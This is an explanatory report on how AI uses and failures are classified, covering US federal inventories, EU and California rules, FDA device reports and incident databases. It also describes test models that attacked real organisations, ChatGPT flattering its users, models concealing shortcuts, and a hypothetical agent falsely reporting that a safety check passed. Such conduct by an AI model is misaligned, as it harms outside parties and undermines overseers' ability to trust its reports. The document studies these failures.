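This makes the presumption much weaker. In 2024, an agency whose software significantly influenced parole decisions had to treat it as rights-impacting unless the agency could show that the software did not meet the definition. Now the agency must first decide whether the software is a principal basis for those decisions, which is usually the disputed point.

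Agencies can also overturn the presumption more easily now. Under the 2024 memo, only an agency's chief AI officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system. The officer then had to tell OMB within 30 days. Under the 2025 memo, another official can make the decision and send written documentation to the chief AI officer, who gives it to OMB on request. Both memos require agencies to publish a summary of each decision with its justification.

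Critics object that the test is narrow and hard to apply. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called it "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because AI often informs a decision made by a human. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

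In the invented housing office, the screening tool might give each applicant a score, which a clerk reads alongside payslips and references. One official could say that the clerk's judgment is the principal basis for the decision, while another could point out that the clerk almost always follows the score. The 2025 memo allows a high-impact label whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the clerk's involvement does not determine whether the label applies. The office could learn more about the score's influence by having clerks decide some cases without it and comparing the results, but the federal inventory includes no request for such evidence.

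Friedler's test would be easier to apply but would cover many more tools. An office might have to test and monitor a search engine or a note summariser because staff consulted it before making a decision. The 2025 memo asks agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to risk. Officials with little time may also do better to examine a few tools thoroughly.

In the 2025 inventory, agencies also gave 110 entries a new label, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Unlike an ordinary "not high-impact" label, the new one at least shows readers that someone considered whether the use was high-impact.

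### How labels changed between 2024 and 2025

Brookings counted 351 uses flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 (16.5% of the inventory) and 445 flagged as high-impact in 2025 (12.3%). The number of flagged uses rose by 27%, but their share fell because the whole inventory grew faster, partly through NASA's research projects.

These totals cannot show how agencies treated the same use under the two labels. For that, Brookings looked at the entries it could match by agency and name:

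| Matched entries | High-impact in 2025 | Not high-impact in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2024 | 175 | 32 | 207 |
| Not flagged in 2024 | 8 | About 800 | About 800 |

The number of flagged entries in 2025 divided by the number in 2024 gives a figure similar to the comparability ratio for causes of death:

Ratio for matched entries = (175 + 8) ÷ (175 + 32) = 183 ÷ 207 ≈ 0.88

If the ratio held for the whole inventory, agencies would have flagged about 310 uses in 2024 under the 2025 label, instead of 351. The rise to 445 would then be more than 40% instead of 27%. So the total could rise even as agencies applied the label more narrowly, because they also reported many new uses.

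However, 0.88 is only a rough estimate. In bridge coding, coders apply both schemes to the same death certificate, but Brookings compared entries that agencies had written about a year apart. In that time, an agency could have changed what a tool did without changing its name. Different officials may also have judged the same tool differently.

The unmatched entries could affect the ratio even more. Of the 351 uses flagged in 2024, 144 (41%) had no match in 2025. The true ratio could be higher than 0.88 if agencies renamed these uses and kept the label, or much lower if they renamed them and dropped the label.

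The ratio also does not show how many individual entries changed label. Of the matched entries, 32 lost the high-impact label and eight gained it. Those that lost it included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that helps FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Those that gained it included uses in health care billing and diagnosis. Brookings also notes that 85% of the matched uses flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label, which suggests some consistency between administrations.

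### Changes around the April 2026 deadline

Agencies kept changing labels in 2026, although the definition had stayed the same since April 2025. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported changes at several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security missed the deadline and posted its update in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared that update with the January version.

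| Use | Change | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department: Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | High-impact to not high-impact | None |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA): records management system | High-impact to not high-impact | No specific reason; the agency described a routine review |
| Homeland Security: mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None |
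| Homeland Security: visa applicant database | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | The tool is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions |
| Homeland Security: "Answer Engine" for airport security | Raised to high-impact | None |

The two Copilot entries were the Energy Department's only deployed high-impact uses, so after the change none of its deployed uses had to meet the requirements. The airport security tool was the only Homeland Security use that moved to a higher risk category. The department described the tool's safeguards but said that an appeal process did not apply.

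When Homeland Security lowered the risk label on the identity tool for travellers, it also removed its earlier answers about safeguards. The current inventory therefore doesn't show what testing or monitoring the agency had reported.

Agencies can also free a system from the duties without changing its label. The 2025 memo exempts pilots if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Homeland Security moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". The Department of Veterans Affairs completed these fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses but moved four others out of deployment. A count of high-impact labels would miss the change to the licence plate reader and might miss some of the Veterans Affairs changes.

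### Correction, change of use or avoidance?

The changes at the Energy Department may well have been corrections. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is a general office assistant, and a laboratory that used it mainly to draft emails would have little reason to call it high-impact. The same may be true of the EPA's records system. Officials may have chosen the stricter label when they were unsure, then looked more closely once that label required work.

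Other agencies seem to have changed their practices. Homeland Security retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to estimate which people in immigration proceedings might abscond. If staff have really stopped using it, the agency has ended a high-impact use, and the duties attached to that use are no longer needed.

An agency might also have dropped a label because it could not finish the safeguards in time. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a deadline also leads officials to reread their entries and notice mistakes. Most of the changes were to a lower-risk label, which could mean that agencies were avoiding duties or that they had been too cautious at first.

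Several kinds of evidence could help to separate these explanations:

- **Records of the system.** Access logs and software versions could show whether the tool or its use changed before the label did.
- **Records of decisions.** If staff almost always followed the AI's output, the claim that it was not a principal basis would be harder to believe.
- **Blind review.** Experts could classify each use from a description, without knowing the agency's label or the deadline, as the Columbia experts did with suicidal events.
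- **A comparison group.** Agencies had to complete the safeguards only for deployed uses. If those lost the label much more often than similar uses still in development, avoidance would be more likely, although officials may also have checked deployed uses more carefully.

The agencies' own written determinations would also help, especially if officials wrote them before the deadline. Outsiders could test the claim in Homeland Security's explanation for the visa database, but they have no such claim to test for the identity tool.

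### The European opt-out and legal avoidance

The EU's AI Act gives providers a formal way to keep a system with a sensitive purpose out of the high-risk class. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the system must not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

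- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that serves one of the listed purposes is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their personal data to evaluate them. A provider cannot use the conditions to opt such a system out. A housing tool that only sorts scanned documents might qualify for the opt-out, but one that ranks applicants by income and rental history probably would not, even if a clerk made the final decision.

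The European Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. It had issued a draft by late May, according to *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (IDPC, 2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

Providers have a financial reason to prefer a lower risk class. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. They study "avoision", or following the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. As a precedent, they describe a 2001 car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less demanding for light trucks.

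A provider could similarly present an educational product as a general-purpose model that schools happen to use, so that lighter rules apply. Or it could add a human reviewer who nearly always accepts the AI's advice, and argue that the system is no longer autonomous enough to count as AI. Yew and colleagues warn that adding a reviewer might not reduce the risk, because people tend to rely too much on such advice.

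*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that companies may also break up or rebrand high-risk systems to stay below regulatory thresholds. For example, a supplier could split a screening tool into one product that reads payslips and another that prepares a summary for the clerk, and claim an exemption for each. Someone who examined each entry separately might not notice that the two products together do most of the screening.

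There is little evidence yet that companies change a system's risk label in response to the AI Act. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on precedents from other areas of law, and Paz offers an argument without data. Most providers have not had to choose a class, because the high-risk rules for these purposes do not apply yet.

### California's count of zero

In January 2025, California reported that its state agencies had no high-risk automated decision systems. The California Department of Technology had surveyed 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that responded reported one (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

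The result was surprising because California's legal test is broad. It covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so a system that only supports a decision can qualify.

| Rule | Part the AI must play in the decision | Who applies the test first |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, 2024 | Principal basis; presumed for listed purposes if it controls or significantly influences the outcome | The agency |
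| US federal, 2025 | Principal basis | The agency |
| EU, for listed purposes | Material influence, or any profiling | The provider |
| California | Assists or replaces a human decision | The agency |

CalMatters (2025) pointed to two systems that seemed to qualify. The corrections department used COMPAS, which scores people in prison on their risk and needs. The employment department had used fraud scores in late 2020 when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of their claims later proved legitimate. The state's chief technology officer said that agencies interpret the law themselves and that the technology department relied on their answers.

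The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), used the same definition and listed six high-risk systems in use. They included COMPAS, which the state had used for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). Another was a risk score based mainly on criminal records. People with the highest score cannot join the state's community re-entry programmes.

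The rise from zero to six was therefore at least partly a change in what agencies reported. KPBS says the technology department attributed it to more thorough checks, including meetings with agencies. But according to the official report, the department interviewed only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can help identify systems that don't belong on the list, but they are unlikely to uncover ones that agencies left out. Six agencies withdrew their reports after reassessing their systems. Press coverage of the first result may also have made agencies more careful, though neither source shows this.

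Avoiding burdensome safeguards is a less obvious motive here than in the federal case, because the California inventory mainly requires agencies to describe their systems, data and precautions. Agencies may still dislike disclosure. The employment department told CalMatters that it keeps its fraud detection confidential to avoid helping criminals. Others may have misread the definition. The broadest test in the table still produced a count of zero, so broad wording does little if nobody checks the agencies' answers.

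### What hospital billing shows

Researchers have better evidence from hospitals, where they can compare diagnoses that gave hospitals different financial incentives. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each stay, based largely on the patient's diagnosis. Many diagnoses have two payment codes, and Medicare pays more for the one used for patients with complications.

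Leemore Dafny (2005) studied a change to these codes in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* Before 1988, patients aged 70 or over received the higher-paying code whether or not they had complications. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. The price gap between the two codes widened, more for some diagnoses than for others. The reform led to large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions.

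Dafny found that recorded complications rose most where the price gap had grown most, especially at for-profit hospitals. There would be no particular reason for this pattern if patients were simply getting sicker. Hospitals responded mainly by changing the codes, and she found little evidence that they admitted more patients with these diagnoses or treated them more intensively.

Some of the new codes may have been accurate, since hospitals might have begun to record minor complications that they had ignored when payment didn't depend on them. Dafny's study shows that payment affected coding, but not how many of the codes were false. Similarly, an agency could have a financial or practical reason to review a label and still choose the correct one.

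The incentives also differ, because hospitals earn more by recording a more serious condition, while agencies save work by recording a less serious risk. Officials do not usually profit personally from a lower label, so the effect on AI inventories could be weaker. Researchers could test for this effect by following Dafny's design and checking whether agencies lower labels most often where the duties are most burdensome.

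### People respond to classification

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995) that people, unlike quarks, can change in response to how they are classified. He described how people learn what others expect of someone with their label and may begin to act differently, so experts then have to revise the label. One of his main examples was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis became better known, the typical number of personalities that patients reported rose from two or three to more than a dozen.

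Changing an ordinary AI tool's inventory entry does not alter its software, just as relabelling a quark does not alter the quark. But the people who build, buy and report the tool know what the label means and can respond to it. They may also get the category itself changed. After consulting companies and others about the AI Act, the European Union narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the grounds for calling a system high-risk, because it feared the old wording covered too much. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient now falls outside the definition unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

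Hacking was mainly interested in how labels change people's understanding of themselves. Costs and deadlines explain most of how an official filling in a form might respond to a label, without assuming any such change. His argument is still useful because a response to a label can change the real risk as well as the record. If the housing office adds a clerk who examines each case and often overrules the screening tool, applicants are safer and a lower label may be justified. But the office could claim the same lower label if the clerk approved every recommendation without reading the file, which would leave applicants at the same risk as before.

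## How are AI failures sorted once they are reported?

Most schemes for sorting AI failures start from the harm somebody suffered. This works for visible events, such as a car crash or a false citation in a court filing, but works badly for faults that appear only across many cases and for deceptions that people catch before any harm occurs. Most databases also lack figures on how much people use each system, so analysts cannot turn the number of reports into a failure rate.

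### Problem reports on medical AI

In the US, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices. Manufacturers must also tell the FDA about any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Each report in the FDA's database has an event type of malfunction, injury or death.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines 823 devices that use AI and 943 reports about them from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports had the label "malfunction", compared with 77% for devices without AI. The researchers write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but their breakdown by product code gives a lower figure, 82% for the four largest codes. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319 reports and a home blood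 glucose monitor had 275, so a total for "AI devices" mostly describes these two.

The labels do not always match the text of the reports. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart test that uses AI, and later had serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. The database lists the event as an injury, but HeartFlow's investigation found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. Both reports labelled "death" concerned the glucose monitor, but nothing in either text suggests that the monitor was involved.

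The patient was harmed, but Babic and colleagues call the injury label inaccurate because the device did not cause the injury. "Malfunction" describes what the device did, while "injury" and "death" describe what happened to the patient. A reader who thinks all three labels describe the device will blame the software for an analyst's mistake.

### Faults that no single case reveals

Each report describes a particular event, but an AI device can have a serious fault that is visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients. Only 30 of them have the disease, when about 80 would if the estimates were right. But an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of none, so the estimate for any one healthy patient could have been correct, and that patient's doctor has no malfunction to report.

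Changes in the patient population cause the same problem. A diabetes tool trained on obese younger men may work less well on thinner older men, even if diabetes is equally common in both groups. The relationship between symptoms and disease can also vary by place or over time, which researchers call concept drift. The device still works as designed, and perhaps nobody has been harmed yet, so none of the three event types applies.

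A device can also work well on average but badly for one group. For example, a skin cancer tool might wrongly flag harmless moles more often in paler patients. Each false alarm looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares error rates between groups.

Analysts cannot easily regroup the existing reports to look for such patterns, because many details are missing. All 943 reports lack the location of the event, so nobody can check whether a tool fails more often in one setting than another. Of these reports, 73% also omit whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes in a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. This would give the FDA some warning of drift before anyone could identify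 an injury.

More detailed categories can help with faults that people do notice. Reports in the FDA's database also have problem codes. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched these codes to 27 international categories, added safety notices from 18 European countries, and compared 903 AI devices, including 43 that had been recalled.

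| Type of problem | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Temperature | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| No report or notice in either source | 826 | 22 (3%) |

"Usage" mainly means people used the device in ways the manufacturer didn't expect. After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with usage problems had about 3.3 times the risk of recall at any given time, and those with "insufficient information" about 3.1 times. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% credible intervals of 0.97 to 10.71 and 0.90 to 12.87. The researchers recorded only whether a problem had appeared in the sources by August 2024, so some problems may have been reported after a recall.

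Half the devices in a residual category were recalled, which is a good reason to read that category's reports. Ren and colleagues suggest that missing information may conceal dangerous malfunctions. Many recalls also came without a warning in the reports, since 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no report or notice at all.

### What AI incident databases count

Unlike the FDA's database, which covers only medical devices, the AI Incident Database covers AI of every kind and relies mainly on news articles and other public documents. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm should be unlikely to have happened in the same way without it.

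Editors group reports of the same event under one incident. For example, a newspaper article about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance and a regulator's later report on the event belong to the same incident. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident.

When the same system again causes similar harm in a similar way, editors can record the new event as a "variant" of the first. They can instead record a separate incident if merging the two would hide important differences, such as who was responsible. A coordinated disinformation campaign may have one entry for the whole campaign and another for a single fake video.

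The number of incidents does not show how many people were harmed, because editors can record harm to many people as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database lists the scandal as one incident, though an editor could have listed the harm to each family separately. Editors would face the same choice if a popular chatbot gave false information to thousands of users.

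Faults that appear only in aggregate results are also hard to sort. Under the current guide, a study that finds unequal results between groups but identifies no particular event normally counts as an "issue", the database's term for a potential or undetected harm. Readers can still find the study, but it isn't counted as an incident.

### Sorting by harm or by cause

The AI Incident Database hosts several category schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, 214 had labels from a scheme based on harm and 188 had labels from one based on causes.

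The harm scheme comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. It also separates harm that happened from near misses and possible future harm. Two incidents could receive the same label if a patient was injured in each, even if the chatbot invented medical advice in one and flattered the patient in the other.

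The scheme based on causes is called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF). Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain that annotators first record the system's purpose, such as translation, then the technology it used, and finally the technical causes of the failure. News reports rarely give the last two, so annotators look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose and ask experts what probably went wrong. They mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, just over half the labels were "potential".

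GMF has no fixed list of causes, so an annotator could add "reward hacking" or "deception" when a case required it. However, none of the five most common known causes on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes misaligned behavior. The most common is "generalization failure", where a system does badly on cases unlike those it was trained on. Using earlier incidents as a guide may also make new causes harder to notice, because an annotator who finds ten similar cases with a familiar label has a reason to choose that label again.

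The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues AI risks, sorts them by area of harm and by cause. The areas of harm are grouped into seven domains, including discrimination, misuse by malicious actors, and the safety and failures of AI systems. The safety and failures domain has a category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. The classification by cause records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

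The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply both schemes to the AI Incident Database. Most incidents in the tracker's safety and failures domain are labelled "lack of capability or robustness", which leaves few in the category for misaligned goals. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the AI Incident Database normally excludes failures that stay within testing, and only 2% of the incidents in the tracker happened before deployment. Journalists also usually cannot tell whether a system made a mistake or misled its users. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) say that current incident monitoring is ineffective at finding AI systems that covertly pursue misaligned goals.

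The largest domain has also changed. In an earlier count on the AI Incident Database's MIT page, the safety and failures of AI systems ranked first, with 270 incidents, and misuse ranked third, with 157. Misuse now ranks first, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. New deepfake scams may explain much of the change, but MIT has also revised its classification tool over time. Classifying the same incidents with both the old and new versions of the tool, known as bridge coding, would show how much of the change came from the revisions.

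The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI news and has proposed a form for official reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out the form's 29 criteria, which its designers selected from 88 candidates. The form covers harm as well as cause. People filing a report can say whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether overreliance, misuse or human error played a part. They can also describe a failure in the model, but Sidhu and colleagues mention no separate category for misaligned behavior.

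AIAAIC, a repository of more than 2,200 incidents and controversies, has an extended scheme with nine types of harm and 69 subtypes (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*). *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a database of incidents involving AI agents, in which every entry must record how the agent failed. Its categories come from OWASP, a software security group, and its editors mark any incident that falls outside them.

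| Scheme | One record | Repeated or similar events | Main basis | Category for misaligned behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device reports | A reported problem with a device | Manufacturers can summarise some malfunctions together | Malfunction or outcome | No |
| CSET | An AI Incident Database incident | Same event merged; similar events may be variants | Harm | No |
| GMF | An AI Incident Database incident | As for CSET | Cause | Annotators can add one |
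| MIT | An AI Incident Database incident | As for CSET | Harm and cause, separately | Yes |
| OECD news monitor | An incident or hazard | Software clusters news articles | Harm | No explicit field for how an agent failed |
| Agent Incident Registry | An incident involving an agent | Public sources linked to one record | How the agent failed | Security categories, with others marked as outside them |

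### How well coders agree

Coders can agree often just because one label is very common. If two coders each labelled 90% of reports "malfunction" at random, they would still agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, coders who agreed on 91% of reports would have a kappa of only 0.5.

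Some evidence suggests that coders find harms easier to classify than causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and tests agreement between coders on a random sample of 150. Before the coders discussed their differences, agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system had failed. This makes sense, since news reports usually say who was hurt but may not say why the software went wrong.

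Coders can agree well on causes when they have better records and few categories. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of a working AI service into four categories by cause, such as infrastructure or configuration. They first tested and revised their rules on a pilot sample. When they later relabelled 31 incidents, kappa was 0.89. Ren and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.80 for European safety notices, which manufacturers write to explain a particular problem.

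Good overall agreement between annotators can hide poor agreement on one category. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), annotators classified how organisations responded to incidents. Their overall agreement was substantial, but their agreement on protections against conflicts of interest was low (kappa = 0.17). A new category for deception could have the same problem, so its designers would need to test agreement on it separately.

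Language models can code far more incidents than people can, with mixed results. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents, and on average the tags they shared made up 71% of all the tags they used. ChatGPT's tags overlapped with the human coders' by about 55%. More recent tools may do better. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But if two experts often disagree about causes, a tool that does equally well will often be wrong too.

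Some disagreement comes from the categories themselves. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a language model matched the human labels for 83% of the risks in MIT's catalogue. One mismatch concerned an ideal system used for a purpose its creators did not intend. The human coders placed this risk under the safety and failures of AI systems, while the language model chose misuse. Both choices are reasonable, but they would lead an analyst to different conclusions about whether the system or its user was at fault.

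### What the law requires before an event counts

Legal definitions determine which failures companies must report. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

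The deadline for a report ranges from two days for harm to infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms. An event that could have killed someone but did not falls outside the definition unless it caused one of the other harms.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It covers similar harms and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which can count before anyone is injured. These include cases in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to another computer.

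California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced "frontier" models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception can count before any harm occurs, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

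Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law was much narrower, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

Suppose a coding agent skips a safety check on software that calculates drug doses, then reports that the software passed. The table shows how different rules would probably treat three possible outcomes.

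| Rule | A built-in monitor catches the false report before release | A hospital installs the software, but a nurse notices a dangerous dose in time | A patient is seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | No | No | Yes |
| California critical safety incident | Only if the agent was deceiving its own developer and this raised catastrophic risk | Same condition | Only if it involved loss of control of a frontier model, or another listed kind |
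| AI Incident Database | Usually no | Yes, as near harm | Yes |
| FDA rules, if the software is a medical device | No | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury | Yes |

The agent's behavior is the same in all three columns. An investigator studying how often agents lie about safety checks would need all three cases, but under most of these rules the first would go unrecorded. The AI Incident Database excludes it because its editors do not usually count an event as near harm when a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This is sensible for a list of harmful events, but it means that a company with good monitoring could catch hundreds of deceptions without adding an incident to the database.

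There are good reasons to limit mandatory reporting. Reports take time to write and review, and a regulator who received every minor error might miss the serious ones. Supporters of wider reporting argue that near misses reveal dangers before they cause harm, and that problems that look trivial individually can be serious in total. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

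### The missing denominator

Even a perfectly classified set of reports would not show how often systems fail. The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that people report

If people use a tool 100,000 times a month, one use in 1,000 fails, and users report a tenth of the failures, there will be 10 reports a month. If reports rise to 20, the tool may have become less reliable, people may be using it twice as much, or they may be reporting twice as large a share of its failures. To distinguish these explanations, an analyst needs the number of uses and some idea of how many failures go unreported.

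This makes it hard to compare products. Babic and colleagues warn that the microbe system and the glucose monitor may have many reports partly because their manufacturers are especially diligent. A heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Incident counts are also a weak basis for comparing AI companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents misbehaved, includes 21 incidents from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may have misbehaved more often, or the company may have looked harder and disclosed more. Ranking companies by such counts would penalise those that disclose their failures.

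Trends are also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database grew from 869 incidents in January 2025 to 1,366 in March 2026, a rise of 57%. Over the same period, more people used AI, journalists may have covered its failures more closely, and editors may have added older events. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a measure of use. They also warn that a product's name can stay the same while the technology behind it changes.

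AI inventories could supply some of the usage data needed to calculate failure rates, but the US federal inventory has no field for how many people use a tool. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form for reporting serious incidents has fields for the system's EU database number and software version. Investigators could use these to connect a failure to a registered product, but they would still need to find out how often people used it.

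Analysts who don't know how many people use each AI agent can partly avoid the problem by comparing the share of each agent's reports that describe a given failure, as drug safety analysts do with the proportional reporting ratio. If 30% of the reports about one agent described deception, compared with 3% for other agents, that agent would deserve investigation. Different reporting habits could still distort the comparison. The method also requires a category for deception, or at least reports detailed enough for someone to add one later.

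## Which alignment-relevant failures do these categories miss, and how were they found?

Developers and government testers have documented several alignment-relevant failures that a typical AI inventory would have missed. People found them by searching stored records of what models had done, noticing odd network traffic, using the product or running experiments, and none of the published accounts attributes a discovery to an inventory.

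| Failure | How people found it | What a typical inventory would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Models under test attacked real organisations | Searches of stored records; a network security alert | Nothing, because such tests usually have no entry |
| An update made ChatGPT flatter its users | Monitoring and user feedback after release | The same entry for ChatGPT as before |
| Models picked up traits from related models, or made the same mistakes | Experiments | Separate entries with no visible connection |
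| A model mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not stop taking them | Comparison of the model's reasoning with its solutions | Nothing |

### Models that attacked real organisations during tests

Testers often assess how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it by setting it a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually turn off some safeguards to see everything the model can do. In 2026 several models left the simulated network during such tests and attacked real organisations.

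In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents involving four of its Claude models. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

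Anthropic reclassified these events within two months. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they could reach was a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned in two ways. Their reasoning was biased, meaning they interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. They were also reckless, because they kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm.

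Anthropic based the new judgment partly on reruns of the incidents. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers added stronger signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was allowed and almost never checked.

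In Google DeepMind's terms, the July account described a mistake, since the models supposedly did not know that they were harming anyone, while the September account described something closer to misalignment. A database that recorded the incidents in July might still list them as configuration errors. Anthropic could revise its view because it had kept full transcripts of the runs. It qualified the new label, noting that the models never pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise and that it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

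Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching old test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, of which there were 141,006 according to its July disclosure. The search missed a fourth incident in the company's own records because its list of runs with internet access was incomplete. Staff discovered the omitted runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found the incident, which dated from January, among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Audits before the models' release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

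The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a separate incident on July 28, 2026. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in total, of which Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

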